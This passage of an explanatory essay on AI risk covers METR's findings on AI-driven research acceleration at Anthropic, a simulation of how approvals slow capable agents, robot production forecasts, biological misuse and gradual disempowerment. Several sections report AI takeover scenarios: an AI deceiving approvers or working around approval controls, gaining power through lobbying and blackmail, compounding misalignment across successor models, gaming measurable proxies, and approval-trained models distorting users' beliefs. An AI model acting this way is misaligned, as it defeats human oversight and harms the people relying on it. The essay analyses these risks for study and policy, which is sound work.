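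METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a randomised experiment, which does not rely on people's impressions. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot with one task. It also compared two generations of AI, so the gain over working without AI would be larger.

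### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from a METR team that worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October 2026. The team reviewed internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment apart from free use of the models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public.

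METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main public evidence, an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is only 1.4 when models from all developers are included. This may be because Anthropic's earlier models scored lower than they should have, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

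METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers reported early signs that this might change. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

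Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could say what kinds of evidence were removed, and these include estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. It warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion.

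The redactions also prevent anyone outside from estimating r, which requires knowing how much effort went into improving algorithms and how much more efficient they became. A doubled pace does not show that r is above 1, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing at the same time.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that its capability index began growing 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models were on the rise. In a separate analysis, it found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models.

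More than half of the earlier period in METR's comparison came before Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025. Some of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from the change in the type of model, with a slow baseline making the recent pace look exceptional. METR lists an unusually slow baseline among the ways it could be wrong, and thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025.

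Growth in computing power for experiments is another possible explanation for the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but experiments are a separate use of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, quadrupling labour makes software progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labour and chips makes it four times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the extra chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. If that is right, limits on computing power for research would considerably slow the loop of AI improving AI.

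In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from the doubled pace of progress and works out how much AI must be helping. If software and training compute each contributed half of past progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour has grown, that requires about nine times as much labour. Ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so she raises the estimate to roughly ten times. Anthropic employees informally report a similar gain of about twelvefold.

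Ten is four times Kwa's central estimate for the spring. Newer models may explain part of the gap, but such a large increase in a few months would be surprising, and the calculation leaves out any extra chips for experiments. Tadepalli's explanation fits both estimates better. Cotra also says that compounding acceleration would naively lead to superintelligence within a year, but this depends on how large a share AI itself contributes and on whether chips keep up.

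The doubled pace still surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz places the result several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

### Anthropic's warning threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It did not say it had observed such a speed-up from its current models. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had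 already crossed the threshold.

METR had criticized Anthropic's earlier reports on the same question. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It found the report's staff survey too small and too coarse to show much, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The report had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

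In August, Anthropic's public report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a fuller version that METR read in private was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold.

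METR said that speeds anywhere from 1.3 to 3 would not surprise it, so a threshold at exactly two will be hard to apply. By the time anyone can show that the pace of progress has doubled, it may have been that fast for months. A rule that also counts an expected doubling is therefore sensible, but it leaves the timing of the warning largely to the company's judgement.

### From faster progress to harm

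Faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare. Suppose hospitals need two years to replace vulnerable software. If AI progress doubles in speed, the hospitals and the legislators who might fund them will not work any faster. By the time the software is replaced, attackers' AI will have improved as much as it would have in four years at the old pace.

Faster AI progress also makes safety tests go out of date sooner. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven months. At the current pace, a model tested a year ago would have managed tasks an eighth as long as today's best model can, compared with nearly a third as long at the earlier pace. If a test found that a model couldn't break into a bank, for instance, that is little evidence of whether a successor that can complete tasks eight times as long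 could do so.

A more capable model does damage only if someone uses it for an attack, connects it to something valuable or fails to contain it. The speed of the damage then depends on what the model can reach and how quickly anyone can stop it. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and it would not have been faster if a laboratory had doubled its pace of research. The faster research might have produced an agent that recognised the danger, or one that got into more accounts.

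AI research is partly an exception, because an AI that builds its successor is already acting. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models train their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. Outsiders would see no damage while this happened. Faster research would shorten the escalation time, because several generations of models could be built in the months it takes to investigate one carefully.

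## Limits set by the physical world and by required approvals

An AI system that becomes very capable inside a laboratory still needs knowledge, equipment and access before it can do much harm outside. How long this takes depends on the kind of harm. Using a stolen password takes seconds, but developing a new material means making samples and waiting for test results.

### Six conditions for a rapid catastrophe

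In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) breaks the idea of a sudden AI catastrophe into six conditions. "Quickly" here means within minutes to a couple of weeks.

1. Someone builds a superintelligent system.
2. The system either already knows enough to cause a catastrophe or lacks some of the knowledge.
3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly.
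4. It quickly turns its knowledge into control, meaning the permissions, tools and physical access to act.
5. The knowledge and the control together are enough to cause the catastrophe.
6. The system uses them to do so without delay.

If all six conditions hold, catastrophe follows quickly. Luuk assumes the sixth and asks whether the others could be met fast enough. He notes that a catastrophe could also happen by accident or more slowly. It does not always require great intelligence, either. Leaders of ordinary ability have caused enormous harm after inheriting an autocratic state, because they controlled its budgets, officials and police.

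The conditions allow for three routes. The dangerous machinery may already exist and be poorly protected, as it was on a small scale at PocketOS, where one token was enough to delete everything. The route may be purely digital, like the attacks on computer networks described earlier, so that the system can learn by trial and error at computer speed. Or the system may first have to invent a physical technology, such as advanced nanotechnology. Luuk argues that the third condition usually fails on this last route, because the necessary experiments take months or years.

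### A simulation of discovery

To measure how much intelligence speeds up discovery, Luuk simulated an agent that tests ideas one at a time. In the harder settings there are 100 potentially useful ideas, ten of which the agent already knows, and 900 useless ones. Some ideas become testable only after the agent has confirmed others. Every test takes a fixed time whether it succeeds or fails, and intelligence affects only which idea the agent tests next.

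With probability b, the agent picks the best available idea. Otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the ideas is productive, its chance of picking a productive one is b + (1 − b) × r. An agent with a higher value, b₁, is therefore faster than one with a lower value, b₂, by this factor:

speed-up = (b₁ + (1 − b₁) × r) ÷ (b₂ + (1 − b₂) × r)

Suppose b is 0.9 for a highly capable agent and 0.1 for an ordinary one, and one idea in 20 is productive. The capable agent picks a productive idea 90.5 percent of the time and the ordinary agent 14.5 percent, so the capable agent is 6.2 times as fast. Its advantage grows as productive ideas become rarer, but it can never be more than 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine, times as fast. If every idea is productive, the two agents are equally fast.

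The table shows the average time each agent took to make every discovery available to it. A digital test takes one time unit and a physical test takes 100. In the settings with approvals, ten key ideas need approval, so testing them takes 20 times as long in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one.

| Setting | Ordinary agent (b = 0.1) | Highly capable agent (b = 0.9) | Perfect chooser (b = 1) | Highly capable agent's advantage over ordinary |
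|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 times |
| Digital with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 times |
| Physical with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 times |

Even a perfect chooser needed 902 time units in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. It needed about nine tests in both settings, and nearly all of the gap arises because physical tests were set to take 100 times as long. Running nine tests in sequence would take nine minutes if each took a minute, or nine months if each took a month.

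### What approvals add

In the digital setting, required approvals cut the highly capable agent's speed advantage over the ordinary agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Luuk concludes that approvals slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. This is true in relative terms, since approvals made the capable agent take 4.9 times as long and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times as long. But they added less time for the capable agent (about 41 units) than for the ordinary one (about 56), and the capable agent with approvals still finished sooner than the ordinary agent without them.

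The added time matters more than the ratio to people trying to stop a failure. If one approval takes a day, 41 time units are about two days, which would be plenty for a company that watches its systems around the clock but little for a government that has to agree on a response.

Approvals in the simulation only add a delay, because nobody ever refuses one. Real approvals can be refused, so they could protect people better than the simulated ones do. They could also protect people less, because a real agent could request several at once, work on something else while it waits, or find a way around them.

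An AI could also deceive the person who approves its actions. Luuk proposes requiring several people to confirm a sensitive action separately, through different channels, so that fooling one of them is not enough. He accepts that such controls are ultimately futile if every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence would eventually find and exploit. Safety would then depend on the AI not being inclined to cause harm. But he sees no reason to assume that every system has such a flaw. He also expects commercial pressure to weaken approval requirements, because approvals take time.

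### Parallel experiments, faster tests and better use of data

The ceiling on the speed-up follows from the simulation's assumptions, so it is not evidence about real research. One assumption is the value of b for an ordinary researcher. If b is 0.1, a perfect chooser can be at most 10 times as fast, and if b is 0.01, at most 100 times as fast. The simulation also assumes that agents cannot run two tests at once or invent a quicker test.

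Parallel experiments could save a lot of time. Suppose there are 1,000 ideas and each takes a week to test. One laboratory would need about 19 years, while 1,000 laboratories could finish in a week if no idea depended on another. But if the goal requires five discoveries that each build on the last, reaching it takes at least five weeks, however many laboratories take part. Luuk similarly replies that parallel work produces more results but often doesn't shorten the wait for the decisive ones. Parallel work also requires money, equipment and permissions, which people can refuse to provide.

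Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's strongest assumption. He points out that a new method needs testing too, but concedes that better instruments could make later experiments much faster. Whether developing a new method saves time depends on how many experiments remain. Suppose it takes ten weeks to develop and cuts each test from a week to a day. It would reduce the total time for 100 remaining tests from 100 weeks to about 24, but the old method would be quicker if only nine tests remained.

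Computer simulation could replace some physical tests, and a superintelligent system might also learn more from existing data. Luuk answers that theories still need confirmation, as with the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. This standard may be too strict for judging danger, because someone can use a device that works without proving why it works. Luuk also cites drug development, in which making a compound takes days to weeks, toxicity tests take weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. The trials exist largely to protect patients, so a developer who didn't care about safety could skip them. Physical experiments may therefore delay beneficial technologies more than harmful ones.

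The AI Futures Project makes a related argument from how quickly teenagers learn to drive. It expects data efficiency, or how much a system learns from a given amount of experience, to improve along with computing power and algorithms. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and a sufficiently efficient AI might learn a great deal about society from them without running new experiments.

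In a comment on the group's essay, a reader who has taught adults to ride motorcycles disputed the driving example. To turn right, a rider must first push the handlebars slightly to the left, yet students do this without instruction and usually without noticing. People may therefore have inherited much of the skill from evolution, so a teenager may already have it before the first hour at the wheel. This weakens the comparison but doesn't show that AI must keep learning slowly, since an AI model also starts a new task with a lot of earlier training.

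In Luuk's model, using data better mainly means wasting fewer tests. The perfect chooser wastes almost none and still has to wait for about nine tests. An AI could need fewer only if one experiment answered several questions at once, which real experiments sometimes do. The AI Futures Project's argument is therefore strongest where existing data already contain the answer, and weakest where someone has to wait to see how a material ages or whether a machine breaks down.

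### Robots and factories

A finished design does no physical harm until someone builds it. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but the trend is unreliable because it started from such a small base.

They then imagine that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand surges at the end of 2027. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The supply of precision gears for robot joints currently limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Allowing for growth in factories and gear supply, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Making 10 million a year would take roughly 20 factories the size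 of Tesla's in Texas, which would be impossible to hide.

These estimates assume that people run the expansion, whereas in *AI 2027* AI runs it, and factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The United States and China set up special economic zones that waive most regulations, and the AI instructs human builders through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. The AI Futures Project admits that robots and factories face more barriers than software, but expects AI to help overcome them, including the bureaucratic ones.

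Other forecasts also show very fast growth after a slower start. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses US data on what 402 industries buy from each other to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, even without new technology. But today's economy has few of the necessary robots, so its first doubling would take several years. Regulation could delay this growth, but he doubts it would stop the growth, because countries that allowed the robots would become much richer than those that didn't.

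Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, predicts that AI would make human manual work far more productive before robots replace it. Combined with the effect of office workers moving to manual jobs, the gain would be about tenfold. The number of robots would then double in about a year at first, and growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. The growth rate would double each time the number of robots had doubled one to five times.

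If the first three doublings take three years and the pace doubles after every three doublings, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. The doubling time would fall below two weeks after almost six years. Across Forethought's range, this would take from about two years to nearly ten.

Forethought thinks doubling times could eventually reach days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days. Fruit flies show that reproduction this fast is physically possible, but not that anyone could build machines that do it. Few people have studied the engineering in detail. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* calls for studies of how much sooner large numbers of AI workers could develop technologies such as nanotechnology, but names only one public example of such a study.

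### Whether an AI would need its own factories

An AI system could also act through people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could keep its power stations, mines and chip factories running if everyone died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, restarting production could take decades, because so much of the knowledge exists only in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this work, because automating it is profitable.

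Until AI can sustain itself without people, a system that killed everyone would also end its own existence. Deliberate extinction within weeks is therefore hard to believe, unless the system is indifferent to its own survival or finds a much faster way to build what it needs. A RAND team that studied nuclear war, pathogens and climate change reported in Scientific American that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for AI to cause extinction. That finding does not cover the collapse of society, which would be much easier to cause.

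An AI's dependence on people protects them less well against a loss of control. In *AI 2027*, people probably lose their last plausible chance to control their future in December 2027, before the special economic zones exist. The AI gains power through good advice, lobbying and occasional blackmail, and governments then build the factories for it. If something like this is possible, people could irreversibly lose control years before the robots are built. Slow construction would help only if officials were still willing and able to halt the work.

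### Biological misuse

Biological misuse could be slow at first and then very fast. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may make dangerous information easier to get. An attacker would still need materials, access to specialised equipment, and practical skills that written instructions don't convey. Preparation therefore takes time and can leave traces, such as orders and deliveries.

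If the attacker released a contagious disease, it could spread without further effort. If infections doubled every three days, they would grow about a thousandfold in a month, and each week of delay in responding would multiply them by five. The AI Futures Project recalls that in early March 2020 some people still dismissed forecasts of a COVID-19 pandemic, arguing that most of the world does not change very quickly. A harmful substance that isn't contagious would not spread this way, so this fast stage would not follow every attack.

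The specific measures Kapoor and Narayanan propose are meant to stop an attack while it is being prepared. They want companies that make synthetic biological materials to screen their orders better, and governments to track access to dangerous materials. They also suggest using AI to assess how risky new compounds are, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences. These measures don't require restricting AI models, and they would work equally well against an attacker who didn't use AI. After a pathogen is released, the response depends on how quickly doctors recognise the first cases and on the supply of protective equipment, treatments and vaccines.

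A long preparation gives people time to respond only if someone notices it. If a supplier reports a suspicious order, the authorities can step in before anyone is ill. Otherwise, the authorities may learn of the attack from the first patients, after the preparation is over.

AI could also shorten the preparation for an attack. Practical skill may be the barrier it weakens most, because the real-time guidance that Forethought expects to make manual workers more productive could also help a novice attacker. Advice alone cannot supply materials that a company refuses to sell. But an attacker could try another company, so screening works best if every supplier does it.

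## Harms that build up over years

Most of the failures described so far start with an event, such as a deletion, a break-in or the release of a pathogen. Some researchers think AI could do its worst damage gradually, through many changes that each seem tolerable or even welcome. People would have years to respond, but they might not agree that anything had gone wrong.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

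In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or irreversible decline. Decisive risk comes from a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources people need to live. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken society until a shock makes it collapse permanently. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much.

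She illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, AI has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has undermined trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. A society without these earlier problems might have recovered, but in the scenario markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars.

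Escalation in this scenario takes more than a decade if measured from the early erosion, but it could take only weeks if measured from the blackout. Kasirzadeh does not estimate either duration, and she says the time axis in her diagram is purely illustrative.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can quickly spread to others, as COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to be global, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, because survivors could still rebuild.

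### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow failure that can happen without an attacker or a collapse. Its argument has five main steps.

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well.
2. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
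3. As AI does more of that work, the systems need people less.
4. The pressure to serve people then weakens, and votes and purchases count for less too.
5. A loss of influence in one system makes it harder to keep influence in the others.

Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people get their money by working. About 60 percent of US output pays for labour. If AI replaces that labour, wages stop giving people a say in what the economy produces. Competition speeds up the change, since firms that wait for human approval tend to fall behind.

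Beliefs that badly harmed the people who held them have tended to disappear along with their communities, which has been a crude safeguard against the most destructive ideas. If AI systems produce and spread most content, a harmful ideology could survive without healthy believers.

Governments have always needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any of these can refuse to cooperate. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar loss of accountability if a state can tax AI profits and use machines for policing and administration. Elections might continue, but the government would risk less by ignoring voters.

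Attempts to fix one system can weaken people's position in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The income keeps everyone fed, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer needs them. Meanwhile, companies can use their growing profits to influence the law and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have less and less influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food, land or energy. Relative disempowerment could easily look like success. Suppose people direct 95 percent of an economy's spending and AI systems direct 5 percent. If human spending grows by 3 percent a year and AI spending by 20 percent, after 20 years people would be spending 81 percent more than at the start but directing only 47 percent of the total.

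### When AI pursues what people can measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a similar decline with a different cause. AI learns most easily to pursue goals that people can measure, and these are often stand-ins for what people want. For example, a police force wants less crime but measures reported crime. At first both fall, but as an AI system gets better at lowering reported crime, it may eventually do so by discouraging victims from reporting crimes or by hiding police failures. Companies might likewise raise profits by manipulating customers instead of making better products.

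The other half of Christiano's essay is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which could end in a sudden loss of control. In the gradual half, people lose the ability to steer society because more and more of it runs on systems that pursue the wrong goals very well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if each AI did exactly what its user asked, because of what competition rewards.

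### Why having years may not be enough

Tom Davidson of Forethought finds the slow pace reassuring. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that people will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it begins, and can use powerful AI to help solve it. He therefore thinks most of the work can wait, unlike work on AI takeovers or coups, where it may be too late to act once the danger is obvious. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* describes the hope that future AI will deal with the problem as a common way of dismissing it.

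Waiting works only if people recognise the problem in time, and rising wages could mislead them just as growth figures could. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple economic model in which wages rise for a while as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

Tests of an AI system before its release can also miss gradual changes in how people use it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI adviser gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. Suppose an adviser makes 100 suggestions a month and one of them is seriously wrong. A user who carefully checks 90 of them will act on a wrong one about once in ten months. If the same user later checks only ten, they will act on a wrong one in about nine months out of ten. Repeating the original test would not reveal this increase, because the adviser itself has not changed.

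People may also notice a harm but disagree about its cause. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare social media with transport. When a vehicle fails, investigators can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers immediately. With social media, researchers still dispute the harm after years of complaints, and regulators have been slow to act. If officials wait for researchers to agree, years of complaints do little to speed up their response.

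Social media is imperfect evidence that slow harms escape control, because if the research is inconclusive, the harm could be smaller than critics believe. Governments were also slow to regulate cars, even though the causes of harm were clear. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of the automobile, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so they want governments to start collecting evidence before the harms are obvious.

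A late response may also have to undo much more than an early one. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagines people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems together would be powerful enough to stop people from reversing the change. Reversing it can become impractical even if the AI systems don't resist. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills that AI will soon replace. A hospital could switch off a faulty diagnostic system in a minute, but if it had stopped training specialists, it might need a decade to replace them. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes the same problem for individuals, who hand over decisions until deciding for themselves only makes their lives worse.

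Finally, a slow decline can end in sudden failure. Suppose a hospital can function for five days without its computers because the staff still know the paper procedures, and that this period shrinks by half a day each year. After three years the hospital could last three and a half days, so a three-day outage would be manageable. After five years it could last only two and a half, and the same outage would put patients in danger. On an ordinary day, nobody would have noticed much difference. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the same thing happens to a whole society, which could lose the ability to recover well before a shock reveals the loss.

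The hospital could prevent such an ending by holding a yearly drill without computers. The drill would reveal the loss, and the staff could practise until they were back at five days. Accumulated weakness is therefore most dangerous where nobody tests for it, or where restoring the lost ability costs more than anyone will pay.

### Who would lose power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, slow, systemic harms such as job losses, inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power matter far more than the catastrophes they discuss elsewhere in their essay. They consider these harms unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They think the harms arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests, with AI amplifying existing instabilities. Kasirzadeh's scenario still relies largely on attackers, whereas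 Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned simply with "the current path of capitalism". They cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, since it brought exploitation and terrible living conditions to fast-growing cities but did not end human control of society.

Kulveit and colleagues would answer that factory owners in the Industrial Revolution still needed workers to run their machines, which gave strikes their force. The main disagreement here is whether AI will remove that dependence, and the history of earlier technologies cannot settle it.

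Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. Even if wages disappeared, he argues, some people would still own companies and other assets, and AI could invest for them. He therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group. If AI systems reliably served their owners, the owners could ask them for honest advice and would learn that they were about to lose control. He also thinks the leaders of the top countries and companies could coordinate, because there are few of them. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power even though AI is aligned is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

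In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. He also doubted that those who hold power formally will keep it in practice. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how much it collects or how it spends the money. Another reader objected that British kings did not lose their power gently, since it took a civil war, an execution and the overthrow of another king. A co-author of Kulveit's added that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power after which their AI does as it pleases.

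Davidson conceded that competition could make people favour handing over control even while they still had money, but he thought this would lead to disaster only if the AI did not represent their interests. Part of the dispute is over the word "aligned", which Kulveit applies to an AI that does roughly what its developer wants, even when the developer is an institution with interests of its own. The practical difference is small for most people, who would lose influence whether it passed to a few owners or to nobody in particular.

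Laws could protect people if they kept the power to make them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a proposal for the legal status of AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that people will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that law and trade protect people from an AI that does not care about them only as long as

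AI's dependence on people + AI's cost of conflict > the share of resources people need.

If the three values were 10, 5 and 8, people would be safe. If the dependence fell from 10 to 2, they would no longer be safe, even though no law had changed. The formula rests on the large assumption that AI is a single party with its own interests, and nobody has measured any of the three quantities.

Another criticism is that people in these scenarios are too passive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička expects people to organise, protest and change course, as they have with earlier technologies. Such responses would make a steady loss of human power less likely but would not guarantee a good outcome. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause sudden conflict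 before the technology arrives, just as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. If so, some harms that build up over decades in these scenarios could arrive abruptly.

### Evidence that people rely on AI

The largest study of people handing their judgement to AI is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic and two of the researchers who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. For example, some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent Claude's words unchanged.

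Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1 percent of those about software development, which accounted for about 40 percent of all use. These numbers measure the potential for harm. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, though this count may miss users who were harmed and never returned to say so.

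Moderate and severe cases also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The data come from conversations that users chose to rate, so the trend could reflect a change in who gives ratings. More worryingly, users gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than other conversations. A company that trains its models to earn approval could therefore encourage behaviour that users later regret, a small example of the problem Christiano described.

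Other researchers study whether people lose skills when they rely on AI. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a large experiment in high schools. *Brainrot* (2026) and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cover a study of programmers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the evidence from doctors who look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles.

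| Participants | Design | Result without AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1,000 maths students | Random assignment to ordinary practice, an unrestricted chatbot or a guided AI tutor | Exam scores 17% lower after using the chatbot, no lower after using the tutor | Tsipursky |
| 52 novice software engineers | Random access to AI while learning a new programming library | Poorer mastery of the library | *Brainrot*; *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* |
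| 19 experienced endoscopists | Comparison before and after their clinics introduced AI | Share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* |
| Logic-puzzle players | Cheaper or more expensive AI help, then none | Poorer results among those who had asked for help | *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* |

The school experiment is the strongest of these because it was large and assigned students at random. It also shows that higher practice scores can hide a loss in learning. Students with the chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice than those without AI, so a teacher who saw only that work would have thought they were learning more. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent without harming exam results, so the tool's design matters a lot. A design like this can prevent a loss, but according to *Designing Against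 Deskilling* (2026), assistants that hold back answers have not yet made people better at working alone than those who never used AI.

The colonoscopy result is much less certain. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find, and other measures, such as the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. In the puzzle experiment, the people who asked for help may already have been weaker players.

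Surveys can show that many professionals worry about losing skills, but not that they have lost any. In a US survey, 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians had this worry (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). In another survey, 319 knowledge workers gave more than 900 examples of using AI, and those who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically about its work (Al-Sibai, 2025, *People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*). That may have been reasonable on easy tasks, and the survey did not test their abilities.

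A lost skill does not always matter. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to 20 years later, surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery. The loss would have mattered more if the new methods had stopped improving, or if the equipment had often been unavailable.

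None of this research measures whether society is losing control. The experiments test individuals over short periods, and the study of Claude examines single conversations, so it can't track how a person's reliance grows over months. People also routinely delegate without losing power. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the danger is permanently losing the means to challenge decisions and change the rules, even if people remain numerous and prosperous. A clinic whose doctors have become worse at finding adenomas can still retrain them or stop using the AI. It would have less control if its doctors were excellent but its insurer refused to pay whenever they overruled the AI.

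## How long it takes to notice and stop a failing AI system

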